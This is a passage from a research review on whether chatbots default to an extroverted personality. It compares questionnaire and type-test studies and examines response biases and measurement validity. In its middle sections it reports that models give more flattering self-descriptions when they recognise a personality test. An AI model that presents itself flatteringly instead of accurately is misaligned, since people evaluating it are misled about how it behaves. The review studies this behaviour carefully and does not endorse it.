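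The letter E also covers a wide range of scores. La Cava and Tagarelli show the default BFI scores only in a chart, but we can calculate two of them from a later experiment in which they told the models to be extroverted. SOLAR's score rose 47.4% to the maximum of 5.0, so its default must have been about 3.39 (5.0 / 1.474). Llama 2 13B rose only 3.8% to reach the same maximum, so its default must have been about 4.82 (5.0 / 1.038).

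Llama 2 13B's extroversion score was 1.82 standard deviations above the human norm used in the cooperation study, higher than about 97% of people. SOLAR's was only 0.23 above, well within the average range. The type test classified both as extroverts, so a finding that 11 out of 12 models are extroverts doesn't mean that 11 out of 12 are unusually extroverted.

An extroverted profile appeared even in models not trained as assistants. In *AI Psychometrics*, Pellert, Lechner and colleagues (2024) gave the BFI to relatives of BERT, which don't hold conversations and were mostly used to classify text. For each item, the researchers presented the possible answers and recorded the probability that the model assigned to each. All six English-language models scored high on extraversion and agreeableness and low on neuroticism.

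This suggests that assistant training may not be the only source of an extroverted profile. People's writing may already lean that way, perhaps because sociable people write more of what ends up online, or because people like to describe themselves as sociable. But the evidence is thin. Caron and Srivastava found that BERT itself scored near the human median, and Pellert and colleagues did not compare their models' extraversion scores with those of a human sample. A multilingual version of DeBERTa also scored higher on extraversion in English than in German.

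Sorokovikova, Rezagholi and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Simulate Big Five Personality Traits*, gave the 120-item IPIP-NEO to GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mixtral. They tested each combination of three temperatures and two versions of the instruction five times. Extraversion averaged 3.68 to 3.85 for GPT-4, 3.29 to 3.58 for Llama 2 and 3.67 to 3.88 for Mixtral. Every average was above the scale's midpoint, but again there was no human norm to compare it with.

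The only difference between the two instructions was the sentence "Answer as if you were a person", which the researchers added to get around refusals. At matching temperatures, it raised extraversion in seven out of nine comparisons, by as much as 0.29 for Llama 2. It also changed which model was the most extroverted. Sorokovikova and colleagues named GPT-4 as the most extroverted, which fits the example in their chart, but with the extra sentence Mixtral scored higher than GPT-4 at all three temperatures. Some of the extraversion in early studies may therefore come from instructions of this kind.

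### The same chatbots as introverts

Type tests also provide most of the evidence against an extroverted default. Besides the Big Five questionnaire, AI Psychometrics Lab used the Open Extended Jungian Type Scales, a free alternative to the MBTI. In 15 runs without a persona, this test gave the type INTJ (introverted, intuitive, thinking and judging) ten times. The rest were INFJ, ENTJ and ISFJ. For five runs, the lab also had a type derived from the Big Five scores, which was ENFJ every time.

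The type derived from the Big Five, ENFJ, differs from the direct test's INTJ in two letters, and both differences are in the warmer direction, extraverted instead of introverted and feeling instead of thinking. One likely reason is how the scores are converted. If the conversion cuts each scale at the midpoint, a moderate extraversion score of 3.40 becomes an E and a high agreeableness score becomes an F. The direct test has its own questions about both preferences, and a chatbot can easily describe itself as kind in one questionnaire and as analytical and reserved in another.

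*Large language models demonstrate distinct personality profiles* (Heston and Gillette, 2025) also reports INTJ and INFJ results from chatbots. Contreras cites it as evidence that type tests and Big Five tests give conflicting results for the same models. So the introverted results aren't enough to dismiss the extroverted ones, or vice versa.

MBTI types are not very reliable for people either. *A critical analysis of MBTI-based personality profiling with large language models* (Tshimula, Galekwa and Chikhaoui, 2026) reviews 26 studies that used language models either to guess people's personalities or as test subjects. It cites earlier research in which only 47% of people received the same four letters when they retook the MBTI five weeks later, while individual letters stayed the same for 61% to 78% of people. The review describes the language models' own profiles as reproducible but dependent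 on context, and often skewed towards answers that make the respondent look good.

The same model can get different letters on different runs of a type test. If a score above 3 counted as an E and GPT-5's 20 BFI runs followed a bell curve, it would be classed as an extravert in about 61% of runs and an introvert in 39%. For GPT-4o, the split would be about 70% to 30%. GPT-3.5-turbo would be classed as an extravert practically every time, because its average was far above 3 and its scores hardly varied. A single type test is therefore nearly worthless for GPT-5, though it is informative for GPT-3.5-turbo.

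Mixtral, a 2023 model from the French company Mistral, has produced perhaps the most contradictory results of all:

- La Cava and Tagarelli classified it as an introvert with the questions from 16Personalities.
- Sorokovikova and colleagues found extraversion scores of 3.67 to 3.88 on the IPIP-NEO.
- In a 2024 study by Li and colleagues, which Contreras describes, it scored only 2 out of 5 for extraversion on the BFI.

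Mixtral's default extraversion score varies between studies. The differences might come from the questionnaires, the prompts or the settings. The studies changed several of these at once, so we can't tell from their results which mattered most.

### Is it warmth or assertiveness?

A total score can also hide which kind of extraversion a chatbot shows. Chittem, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025), in *SAC*, measured narrower traits in GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They used 163 IPIP items that follow the 16 Personality Factor model, an older system by the psychologist Raymond Cattell with 16 traits instead of five. These are the default scores for the six traits that have most to do with extraversion:

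| Trait | GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warmth | 4.60 | 4.90 | 4.70 |
| Friendliness | 3.40 | 3.80 | 3.20 |
| Assertiveness | 3.40 | 3.40 | 3.30 |
| Gregariousness | 2.80 | 3.00 | 2.20 |
| Reserve (high = introverted) | 3.60 | 2.40 | 3.10 |
| Introversion (high = introverted) | 3.20 | 2.30 | 3.60 |

All three models score close to the maximum on warmth, only a little above the midpoint on assertiveness, and at or below it on gregariousness. They differ most on introversion, where Gemini scores 1.3 points higher than Claude. GPT-4o and Gemini come across as kind and fairly private, which is not what most people mean by an extrovert. Claude is more outgoing on most of these traits.

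A rough calculation shows how much warmth contributes. We can reverse the last two traits, so that high scores always mean extroverted, and average all six. This is not an official extraversion scale, but it allows us to remove one trait at a time:

| Average | GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six traits | 3.23 | 3.73 | 3.12 |
| Without assertiveness | 3.20 | 3.80 | 3.08 |
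| Without warmth | 2.96 | 3.50 | 2.80 |

Leaving out assertiveness changes the averages by less than 0.1, but leaving out warmth lowers them by 0.23 to 0.32. Without warmth, GPT-4o and Gemini fall from above the midpoint to below it, so they look slightly introverted instead of slightly extroverted.

Chittem and colleagues did not use a specific human sample. They note that people typically average around 3 on such scales, which is too vague to show whether the models' gregariousness is low for a person. But warmth scores of 4.6 to 4.9 would be high by almost any norm.

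Warmth could help explain why results differ between questionnaires. Friendliness and cheerfulness make up a third of the IPIP-NEO's extraversion items, while the BFI's are mostly about being talkative, energetic, assertive and outgoing. A chatbot that is warm but not especially outgoing should therefore score higher on the IPIP-NEO. GPT-4 did score higher on the IPIP-NEO (3.68 to 3.85) than GPT-4o on the BFI (3.15), but these are different models, so this is only a hint. No study yet gives both questionnaires to the same current chatbots and publishes the facet scores.

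Warmth can't be the full explanation, because GPT-3.5-turbo reached 3.78 on the BFI. It also doesn't seem to explain why some models are more extroverted than others. Contreras also wrote a questionnaire about chatbots' own habits, with statements such as "I often express enthusiasm when a user shares something interesting or exciting". Agreeing with this statement lowers a model's score on a trait called deference. All 25 models averaged below 2 out of 5 on this trait, so they probably agreed with most statements of this kind. If nearly every chatbot describes itself as warm, warmth raises all their extroversion scores by a similar amount.

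The models that rated themselves as more extroverted on the BFI also tended to rate themselves as bolder, meaning more original, confident and opinionated (correlation 0.53), and as less responsive to the user's needs (−0.47). Neither correlation was statistically significant once Contreras corrected for the number of tests, and the sample was small, at 25 models. Still, the results suggest that warmth may push chatbots as a group towards the extroverted end, while boldness may account for some of the differences between them.

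### The scores side by side

All these scores are on the 1-to-5 scale and come from models with no assigned persona, apart from the mild "as if you were a person" instruction in some of the 2024 runs.

| Study | Date | Models | Test | Extraversion | Comparison used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents* | June 2026 | GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o (history), GPT-5 | BFI, 44 items | 3.78, 3.15 and 3.10 | Human mean of 3.18 |
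| Contreras | Tested March 2026 | 25 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 | BFI, 44 items | About 3.65 (3.89 on normally keyed items, 3.26 on reverse-keyed) | The other models |
| AI Psychometrics Lab | April 2026 | 12 models, including GPT-5.2 and Grok-4.1-fast | IPIP-NEO, 120 items | 3.40 on average | None |
| AI Psychometrics Lab | April 2026 | Same project | Direct type test | INTJ in 10 of 15 runs | Type categories |
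| Chittem and colleagues | 2025 | GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 163 IPIP items | No total; gregariousness 2.2 to 3.0 | Rough human average of 3 |
| La Cava and Tagarelli | Models of early 2024 (history) | 12 open models | 16Personalities | Mostly ENFJ | Type categories |
| La Cava and Tagarelli | Models of early 2024 (history) | SOLAR, Llama 2 13B | BFI, 44 items | About 3.39 and 4.82 | None |
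| Sorokovikova and colleagues | January 2024 (history) | GPT-4, Llama 2 70B, Mixtral | IPIP-NEO, 120 items | 3.29 to 3.88 | None |
| Pellert and colleagues | January 2024 (history) | Six BERT-type models | BFI, 44 items | High, shown in a chart | None |

Almost every mean score in the table is above 3, which explains why so many studies describe chatbots as extroverted. But only one of these studies compared the models with a specific sample of people, and two of its three models were average. In the other studies that give enough detail for a rough comparison, the results range from SOLAR, which was average, to Llama 2 13B, which was more extroverted than nearly everyone.

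The scores don't show a consistent trend over time from extroverted early models to average recent ones. GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-5 do fit that trend, and they are the only models in the table that allow a clean test of it, because the same researchers gave the same questionnaire to successive models from one company. But the 25 models from March 2026, which are mostly newer than GPT-5 and took the same 44 items, averaged around half a point higher.

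OpenAI's models may be less extroverted than others. Contreras tested four of them. If all four had scored 3.10, as GPT-5 did, the other 21 models would need to average about 3.76 to produce the overall mean, which is high but possible. The procedures also differed. Contreras opened a new conversation for each item and told the models there were no right or wrong answers, while the cooperation study used a prompt from earlier research and set GPT-5 to reason as little as possible. Giving GPT-5 and a few models from other companies the BFI under both procedures would show how much of the half-point gap comes from the models and how much from the procedure.

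## Telling a trait from a habit of answering

A chatbot can score high on extraversion without having an extroverted default persona. It may choose the answers that make the best impression, or agree with most statements whatever their content. More basically, the extraversion items may not measure a single trait in language models, in which case their average has no clear meaning. Each problem has its own check.

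### Answers that make a good impression

Social desirability bias is the tendency to give answers that make the respondent look good. It can affect extraversion scores because people usually see extraversion, openness, conscientiousness and agreeableness as good qualities, and neuroticism as a bad one.

Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, looked for this bias by changing how many items a model saw at once. They split a 100-item IPIP questionnaire into batches of between 1 and 20 items and started a new session for each batch, so the model never saw earlier batches. They tested text-davinci-002, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from OpenAI, Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3 Opus from Anthropic, PaLM 2 from Google, and the 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3 from Meta. These are GPT-4's average scores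 over 30 trials:

| Trait | One item at a time | 20 items at once | Shift in human standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 3.00 | 3.74 | +0.89 |
| Agreeableness | 3.64 | 4.41 | +1.20 |
| Openness | 3.31 | 4.09 | +1.40 |
| Conscientiousness | 3.25 | 4.20 | +1.42 |
| Neuroticism | 2.87 | 2.02 | −1.11 |

The average shift was 1.20 human standard deviations, and every trait moved in the flattering direction. The model and the items were the same in both columns, so the difference must come from how the items were presented. On extraversion, GPT-4 moves from about average, 0.29 standard deviations below the human mean, to extroverted, 0.64 above it. The human mean comes from Soto and John's internet sample, which took a different questionnaire, so this comparison is only a rough guide.

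All eight models showed the bias, but to different degrees. Between one item and ten, the average shift was 1.06 human standard deviations for GPT-4, 0.98 for Llama 3, 0.62 for Claude 3 Opus and 0.48 for GPT-3.5. It was below 0.4 for the other four, including Llama 2, which shifted by only 0.18.

Salecha and colleagues suspected that the models were recognising the test, so they showed them randomly chosen items and asked where the items came from. With five items, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 identified a personality survey more than 90% of the time, PaLM 2 55% and GPT-3.5 45%. The researchers then told GPT-4 that it was completing a Big Five survey. It gave more flattering answers even when it saw a single item, and the shift was about as large as when it saw five items without being told. GPT-4 can't have been copying its earlier answers in the single-item case, because there were none.

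The bias stayed about the same whether the researchers shuffled all the items, shuffled them only within each trait or kept the original order. It also persisted when they paraphrased the items by hand, which suggests that it doesn't depend on memorised wording, and it appeared at temperatures from 0 to 1.2.

Only reverse-keying reduced the shift. Salecha and colleagues wrote one version of the questionnaire with every item normally keyed and another with every item reverse-keyed, using negations. GPT-4's scores shifted by an average of 0.76 points on the first version, close to the shift on the original questionnaire, and by an average of 0.37 points on the second, still in the flattering direction. If larger batches had merely made GPT-4 agree more, its extraversion score on the second version should have fallen, since every extraversion item there described an introvert. Acquiescence may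 therefore account for some of the shift, but not all of it.

The experiment shows that GPT-4's extraversion score depends on the setting, but it doesn't show which setting gives the better measurement. The one-item score of 3.00 could be GPT-4's real level of extraversion, and anything above it flattery. But all five one-item scores were fairly close to the midpoint, so the model may instead have been giving noncommittal answers to statements that arrived without any context. A recognisable questionnaire might then prompt a more definite self-description, which happens to be flattering.

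Flattery probably does not explain every extroverted score. A flattering answer can be true, since a chatbot that really is patient and friendly should say so. GPT-4's extraversion score also moved less than its score on any other trait, measured in human standard deviations. In *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents*, GPT-4o and GPT-5 had very flattering scores for openness and neuroticism but average ones for extraversion, which a general tendency to give flattering answers would not predict. And the 25 models that Contreras tested averaged about 3.65 on extraversion even though each item came in a new conversation.

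Asking items separately reduces the bias but may not remove it, because a model may recognise the test from a single item. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025) found that most of the models it examined had absorbed well-known inventories, including the 44-item BFI, from their training data. In one of its examples, GPT-4o recognises a single item from a ten-item version of the BFI and links it to extraversion.

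### Making flattery useless

A different check is to offer only choices that look equally good. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026) built such a questionnaire by having GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro rate the desirability of 98 IPIP statements on a nine-point scale, then selecting 30 pairs. The two statements in a pair describe different traits, but their desirability ratings differ by at most 0.18 points. An invented example is "Make friends easily" paired with "Get chores done right away". The respondent marks on a seven-point scale which statement is more accurate, so it can't fully claim both.

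Okada and colleagues gave the 60 statements to nine models from the GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5 families, once as ordinary ratings and once as pairs. Each model played 50 invented people with known Big Five profiles, first under an instruction to answer honestly and then under one to make the best possible impression. For each trait, the researchers divided the average shift between the two instructions by the standard deviation of the shifts across the 50 people:

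$$d_z = \frac{\text{mean shift}}{\text{standard deviation of the shifts}}$$

This is a different unit from the human standard deviations in Salecha and colleagues' results, so the sizes aren't comparable. Testing nine models on five traits gave 45 shifts. All 45 were statistically significant and in the flattering direction on the ordinary ratings, but only four were significant on the pairs.

Scores from the paired comparisons matched the assigned profiles less closely than scores from ratings did, although the correlation mostly stayed at 0.5 or above. This may be partly because 30 comparisons provide less information than 60 ratings. Ordinary ratings may still be the better choice for an evaluator who only wants to know whether a model has adopted a persona and has no reason to expect flattery.

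The experiment shows that models can make themselves look good when asked to, but not that they do so by default. Okada and colleagues assigned profiles to the models instead of testing their unprompted default because they needed known targets to check the scores against. The same pairs of statements could also help test a default persona. If a chatbot with no assigned persona still scored as extroverted when every extroverted statement was paired with an equally attractive one, desirability would be a poor explanation for the score.

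### Agreeing with everything

Acquiescence affects the score in a way that depends on the questionnaire. Suppose a model answers 4, or "agree", to every item. A normally keyed item then earns 4 points and a reverse-keyed one earns 2. Here is its extraversion score on three real questionnaires and on an invented one without reverse-keyed items:

| Questionnaire | Normally keyed | Reverse-keyed | Calculation | Extraversion |
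|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFI-2 | 6 | 6 | (6 × 4 + 6 × 2) / 12 | 3.00 |
| BFI | 5 | 3 | (5 × 4 + 3 × 2) / 8 | 3.25 |
| 120-item IPIP-NEO | 18 | 6 | (18 × 4 + 6 × 2) / 24 | 3.50 |
| Invented, unbalanced | 10 | 0 | (10 × 4) / 10 | 4.00 |

The model's answers show no preference between parties and solitude, yet its scores range from middling to clearly extroverted. The balanced BFI-2 avoids wrongly rating the model as extroverted, but its score of 3.00 is no more informative than the others, because the answers don't form a consistent self-description.

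To detect this, an evaluator has to look at the two kinds of items separately. Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, defined a respondent's agree bias as the average score on normally keyed items minus the average score on reverse-keyed items, after reversal:

$$a = \bar{s}_{\text{normal}} - \bar{s}_{\text{reversed}}$$

A consistent respondent scores about the same on both, so *a* is near 0. For the model in the table, *a* is 4 − 2 = 2, and for a model that always answered 5, it would be 4.

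Sühr and colleagues calculated this agree bias for three models and for more than a million people who had taken a 50-item IPIP questionnaire online. The human average was close to 0. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 both had a bias of about 1.5, which was extreme by human standards (p < 0.005). GPT-4's was 0.6, higher than 89% of people's but well within the human range.

How much could a bias of this size raise an extraversion score? If a model's level on the trait is *T*, and acquiescence adds *a*/2 to its agreement with every item, then normally keyed items average *T* + *a*/2 and reverse-keyed ones average *T* − *a*/2 after reversal. For a scale on which a share *p* of the items is normally keyed, the score is

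$$T + \frac{a}{2}(2p - 1)$$

On the BFI, *p* is 5/8, so an agree bias of 1.5 adds 0.75 × 0.25, or about 0.19 points. Subtracting this from GPT-3.5-turbo's BFI score of 3.78 gives 3.59, which is 0.46 standard deviations from the human mean instead of 0.67. This is only an estimate, because the bias was measured on a different questionnaire and averaged over all five traits.

For Contreras's 25 models the correction needs no borrowed figure. Giving the two kinds of items equal weight cancels the bias, and the average of 3.89 and 3.26 is 3.58, slightly lower than the original 3.65. The standardised difference falls from +0.53 to +0.44. (If 3.26 is the models' agreement before reversal, the corrected score is 3.32 and the difference +0.15.)

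Both corrections are small, but each moves a score from just above the average band to just inside it. Acquiescence can change how a borderline score on the BFI is classified, and its effect could be twice as large on the 120-item IPIP-NEO. It can't turn an introverted self-description into a strongly extroverted one unless the questionnaire is badly unbalanced. It is also easy to correct, so acquiescence alone is a weak reason to reject questionnaires.

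### Rankings that mostly measure the bias

Acquiescence is a bigger problem when comparing models with each other. In *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) gave the 300-item IPIP-NEO to 56 instruction-tuned models. These included 46 open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and ten proprietary models from the Claude, GPT-5.4, Gemini, Qwen and Grok families. They presented each item in a new conversation at temperature 0 and compared the models' answers with those of 20,993 people.

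They assumed that every answer combines a trait with a bias:

$$x = m + k(\theta - m) + b + \varepsilon$$

Here *m* is the midpoint of the scale, *θ* is the respondent's trait level, *b* is the bias and *ε* is random noise. The keying *k* is +1 for an item that describes an extrovert and −1 for one that describes an introvert. The trait therefore pushes answers to the two kinds of items in opposite directions, while the bias pushes them in the same direction.

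A simple test is to compare answers to extroverted and introverted statements. People who agree that they love large parties tend to disagree that they prefer to be alone, and across people the average answers to the two kinds of statements had a correlation of −0.75. Across the 56 models the correlation was +0.81, meaning that models that agreed more with the extroverted statements also tended to agree more with the introverted ones.

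The correlation, *ρ*, can be converted into the share of the differences between respondents that comes from bias, leaving random noise aside:

$$\frac{\sigma_b^2}{\sigma_\theta^2 + \sigma_b^2} = \frac{1 + \rho}{2}$$

For extraversion, this is about 90% among the models and 12.5% among people. Across all five traits, it ranged from 81% to 90% for models and from 9% to 16% for people. Five models gave the same number to every item, but the extraversion correlation was still +0.74 without them. Leaving out the reverse-keyed items that contain a negation hardly changed the results, so the models weren't just misreading negations.

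The same bias can make a questionnaire look reliable. Meyer and colleagues added 24 scales and tasks on risk-taking to the five personality scales. Models' answers were most consistent on scales with few or no reverse-keyed items (Cronbach's alpha of 0.85 to 0.96), while consistency was around zero on balanced scales. The larger a scale's share of reverse-keyed items, the less consistent the models' answers were, with a correlation of −0.95, compared with −0.41 for people. Contreras's results fit this pattern, since the normally keyed extraversion items were far more consistent on their own than the full scale.

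These findings undermine rankings of models, but they concern differences between models, not their average level. Bias cancels out on a balanced scale, so researchers can still ask whether chatbots as a group describe themselves as more extroverted than people do. With the bias removed, Meyer and colleagues' estimates clustered near the midpoint on all five traits. That is hard to reconcile with other studies, in which chatbots appeared very agreeable and calm.

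The choice of models may explain some of this. Half of the open models had 7.5 billion parameters or fewer, and most people use much larger chatbots. However, the link between parameter count and bias was weak and not statistically significant for any trait. The proprietary models had less bias overall, although their bias on extraversion was still about twice that of the median person. Meyer and colleagues treated the proprietary results as descriptive because there were only ten such models.

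An evaluator can therefore run the test on a single chatbot before trusting its score. Subtracting 3 from the chatbot's average raw answer, with the two kinds of items weighted equally, gives an estimate of *b*. A large positive or negative estimate is a reason for caution about the score. Meyer and colleagues also suggest reversing the answer scale on half of the items, so that 5 sometimes means "very inaccurate", but nobody has tested whether this separates the trait from the bias.

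### Whether the items form human traits

Even if a chatbot's answers are neither flattering nor biased towards agreement, its extraversion score may not measure a single trait. The score averages talkativeness, assertiveness and energy, which go together in people but may not in language models.

Psychologists call the relevant property measurement invariance. In a simple model, the answers to a questionnaire, *X*, depend on an underlying trait, *W*:

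$$X = \lambda W + \varepsilon$$

The loadings, *λ*, describe how strongly each item reflects the trait, and *ε* is everything else that affects the answers. A test is invariant between two groups if these relationships are the same in both. Psychologists check this before comparing, say, people who speak different languages. If the check fails, either the test is flawed or the trait itself is different in the two groups, according to *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025), a later position paper by Sühr and other researchers.

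Sühr and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 with the 60-item BFI-2. Finding out which answers go together takes many respondents, so they had each model play 100 fictional people, each described in a few short statements about things like hobbies and jobs. They then used statistical methods to find groups of items whose answers rose and fell together. In people, the items form five groups that match the Big Five. None of the three models produced this pattern, whether the items were presented separately or in one conversation, although GPT-4 showed parts of it.

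The expected structure fitted the models' answers poorly. On an index where 0.95 or more counts as acceptable, GPT-4 reached 0.58 at best for all five traits together, GPT-3.5 0.36 and Llama 2 0.32. Yet Llama 2 had an average Cronbach's alpha of 0.94 when it saw the items together, higher than the human figure of 0.87. The test would therefore seem to work better on Llama 2 than on people if judged by alpha alone.

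Human answers don't fit the five-trait model perfectly either. Their fit index was 0.71, in data from a different questionnaire. When Sühr and colleagues examined one trait at a time, GPT-4 scored 0.78 and people 0.79. When they divided each trait into its three facets, the human fit rose to 0.90, but GPT-4's fell to 0.55. GPT-4's answers to the extraversion items seem to have had something in common, but they did not divide into the facets that psychologists expect.

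The short descriptions may be partly to blame. A line about being vegan and practising yoga gave the model little basis for consistent answers about assertiveness. Using a different set of simulated profiles, Serapio-García and colleagues found that scores were reliable and valid for some models, especially larger and instruction-tuned ones. Sühr and colleagues accept that the PaLM models in that work may simulate people better, or that its 300-item questionnaire may suit models better than the BFI-2. But they object that high reliability figures can't settle the matter without a check of the underlying structure.

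A much larger test in 2026 also failed to find the five traits. In *Personality Without Persons?*, Zierahn first compared five inventories for content validity, or how well the items suit what they are meant to measure. The original human items fell short, but items adapted for language models could be sufficient. Even with better items, four of the Big Five merged into one in the answers of 244 models, with correlations of at least 0.92. Two scores that correlate at 0.92 share about 85% of their variation, so a model's score on one of these traits closely predicts its scores on the other three. In people, different traits are only weakly related.

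A general tendency to give favourable answers could produce such a merger, as could a shared response bias. In either case, the scores would not be separate facts about a model. However, Contreras found five replicable factors with a questionnaire written for chatbots, which suggests that models' answers can have their own structure even when they don't fit the human one.

Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Aren’t Human*, approached the problem from the definition of personality. They listed six properties that psychologists expect of a trait. It should:

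- be an internal disposition
- stay fairly stable over time
- remain consistent across situations
- distinguish individuals from each other
- influence behaviour
- summarise that behaviour in suitable terms

After reviewing the literature, they concluded that language models do not fully meet any of the six. They also noted that findings are more mixed for extraversion than for the other four traits.

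Their review also includes contrary evidence. Some studies found internally consistent answers, similar scores over time, and effects of a prompted personality on models' writing and risk-taking. How much the six criteria matter depends on what a researcher claims. To claim only that a chatbot's output regularly resembles that of extroverted people, a researcher doesn't need to show an inner disposition, but does need to show consistency across situations and some connection to behaviour, which are also in dispute. Zierahn and colleagues allow that personality tests may be a practical way to describe how a chatbot interacts with people, if researchers validate the tests first.

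### Where the default comes from

Researchers often attribute chatbots' flattering profiles to training on human preferences, in which people compare a model's replies and the developer adjusts the model to produce more of the kind they liked. If people prefer cheerful, sociable replies, the model should become more extroverted. Neuroscience News, summarising the work of Salecha and colleagues, attributes the bias to human feedback. Sühr and colleagues suggest that the agree bias could arise because people favour models that agree with them. Both explanations are inferences, because neither study compared models before and after this training.

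Meyer and colleagues doubt that preference training explains the response bias they measured. A habit of pleasing people should make models agree too much, but some of their models disagreed too much. They also point out that their analysis would count social desirability as a trait, not as bias, because the desirable answers to extroverted and introverted statements are opposite. These points are evidence against preference training as a cause of the differences between models, but it could still make all of them somewhat more flattering.

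Direct comparisons of models before and after assistant training don't show a consistent change in extraversion. Zierahn compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions and found a general shift towards socially desirable traits. *The Personality Illusion* (2025) found such shifts in openness, agreeableness and neuroticism but no significant change in extraversion.

Lee, Lim and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Have Distinct and Consistent Personality?*, even found lower extraversion in models with assistant training than in base models. Their test, TRAIT, replaces self-ratings with 8,000 multiple-choice questions about everyday situations. In one, a person who walks to clear their mind finds that inviting friends makes the walks social instead of peaceful, and asks what to do. Two of the four answers fit an extrovert, such as continuing the social walks, and two fit an introvert,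 such as walking alone. A model that always favours the extroverted answers scores 100. The four base models averaged 46.9, and the five with assistant training, including GPT-4 and Claude, averaged 32.8.

Those two groups contained mostly different models, so Lee and colleagues also followed one model, Llama 2 7B, through its training. Other researchers had tuned it on examples of good replies to make Tulu 2. This tuning lowered its extraversion score by 22.9 points, making it favour introverted answers. Further training on preferences added back only 1.6 points.

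This comes closest to a real test of the preference explanation, but it follows only one small model from 2023, and the preference data came from ratings by GPT-4, not by people. TRAIT also measures what a model recommends to somebody else. A chatbot could advise a quiet walk and still describe itself as outgoing, which may be why Lee and colleagues' results differ from those of questionnaires.

The assistant role is another possible cause. An assistant is supposed to be responsive, friendly and willing to talk, and a model that plays one may answer a questionnaire in character. Lee and colleagues note that the profile of their assistant-trained models resembles what people want in a good teaching assistant, but they did not test whether the role causes it. Tosato, Lemay and colleagues, in *LLMs and Personalities*, varied the role by prompt and found that scores changed more predictably with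 model size when the prompt assigned the assistant role. This suggests that the role affects the answers, but not that it makes them more extroverted. The role might even lower extraversion, since a good assistant listens and lets the user take charge.

The last explanation is that the leaning comes from the training text. Pellert and colleagues' results fit this idea, since their BERT-type models scored high on extraversion without being trained as assistants. Lee and colleagues' results do not, since their base models chose extroverted answers slightly less than half the time. There is better evidence that the examples used in later training matter. Lee and colleagues trained a program to judge whether a text expresses a high or low level of a trait, and applied it to Tulu 2's training data. Introverted examples outnumbered extroverted ones, and the model became less extroverted. The balance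 of the data matched the direction of the change for seven of the eight traits they measured. The preference data was almost evenly balanced, which fits the small changes it caused.

A match in direction across eight traits is only a correlation, and the traits are related to each other. A stronger test would be to tune several copies of one base model on examples that differ only in how outgoing the writing is. Each copy would then take the same balanced questionnaire, once with the assistant role in its prompt and once without, to separate the effect of the tuning examples from the effect of the role.

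## Judging extraversion from what chatbots write

A researcher can collect ordinary text from a chatbot and have people or programs rate the author's extraversion. This method, called observer rating, avoids some of the problems with questionnaires, because a chatbot explaining a recipe has no statements to agree with and no obvious reason to describe itself flatteringly. But raters can make mistakes, such as confusing a topic or writing style with personality.

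### What different raters respond to

People can judge extraversion quite well in someone they know, but a stranger reading a single page has much less to go on, so researchers average several raters. If the scores of any two raters correlate at *r*, the average of *k* raters has a reliability of

$$r_k = \frac{k\,r}{1 + (k-1)\,r}$$

With an *r* of 0.3, the average of ten raters' scores has a reliability of 0.81. Averaging reduces the effect of each rater's quirks, but not of quirks they share. If all ten think exclamation marks are a sign of an outgoing author, exclamation marks will still raise the average extraversion score.

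Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC), the best-known word-count program, calculates what share of a text's words belongs to categories such as social life or positive emotion. It ignores context, so "I avoid parties and rarely see my friends" still adds to the social count.

The length of a chatbot's writing depends heavily on the task, so it is an unreliable clue to extraversion, even though extroverts tend to be talkative. In *Can LLMs Generate Behaviors for Embodied Virtual Agents Based on Personality Traits?* (2025), agents prompted to be extroverted wrote more in an icebreaker than introverted ones. But *Stories of Your Life as Others* (2026) found almost no relation between word count and personality in life stories that GPT-4.1 wrote for assigned characters.

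A trained classifier learns from texts by people whose personality scores are known, and picks up whatever features separate high scorers from low scorers. Some of these may have little to do with sociability. *Experiences Build Characters* (2026) hypothesizes that classifiers rate text with many commands as extroverted because it sounds assertive. If so, a chatbot that wrote "Preheat the oven. Beat the eggs." would be rated more extroverted than one that described the same steps without commands.

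Another language model can also judge the conversations. *Personality Expression Across Contexts* (2026) used all three automatic methods on the same conversations, but only the judge model received a description of the task. This is an advantage, because the task, rather than extraversion, may explain why an agent talks a lot during a negotiation.

Language models have had some success judging personality from text written by people. *Can ChatGPT Read Who You Are?* (2023) had an early ChatGPT rate the personalities of 155 Czech writers from their texts. Extraversion was among the traits it inferred best, and on some traits it did as well as human raters or better. ChatGPT also tended to give flattering scores on every trait.

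To study what such judgements are based on, Harbison and Goel (2026), in *LEX-EC*, had five models, including GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, label people as high or low on each Big Five trait from a single text. They then compared the labels with the people's questionnaire results. The texts were Facebook statuses (17 words on average), students' introductions to an online course (89 words) and stream-of-consciousness essays (672 words). The statuses gave little stable evidence of any trait, and the essays gave broader but still weak evidence.

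The introductions contained a signal for extraversion. The signal weakened when Harbison and Goel masked topical and demographic words, leaving mainly grammatical words, emotional words and words about thinking. The models therefore seem to have relied partly on what the students wrote about, such as their hobbies. When told to focus on linguistic style, GPT-4o-mini gave different reasons for its labels but still mentioned topics.

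Judging extraversion by topic is a particular problem with chatbots, because users choose most of the topics, so the judge is partly rating the user.

### Self-ratings and open answers in the Mainz study

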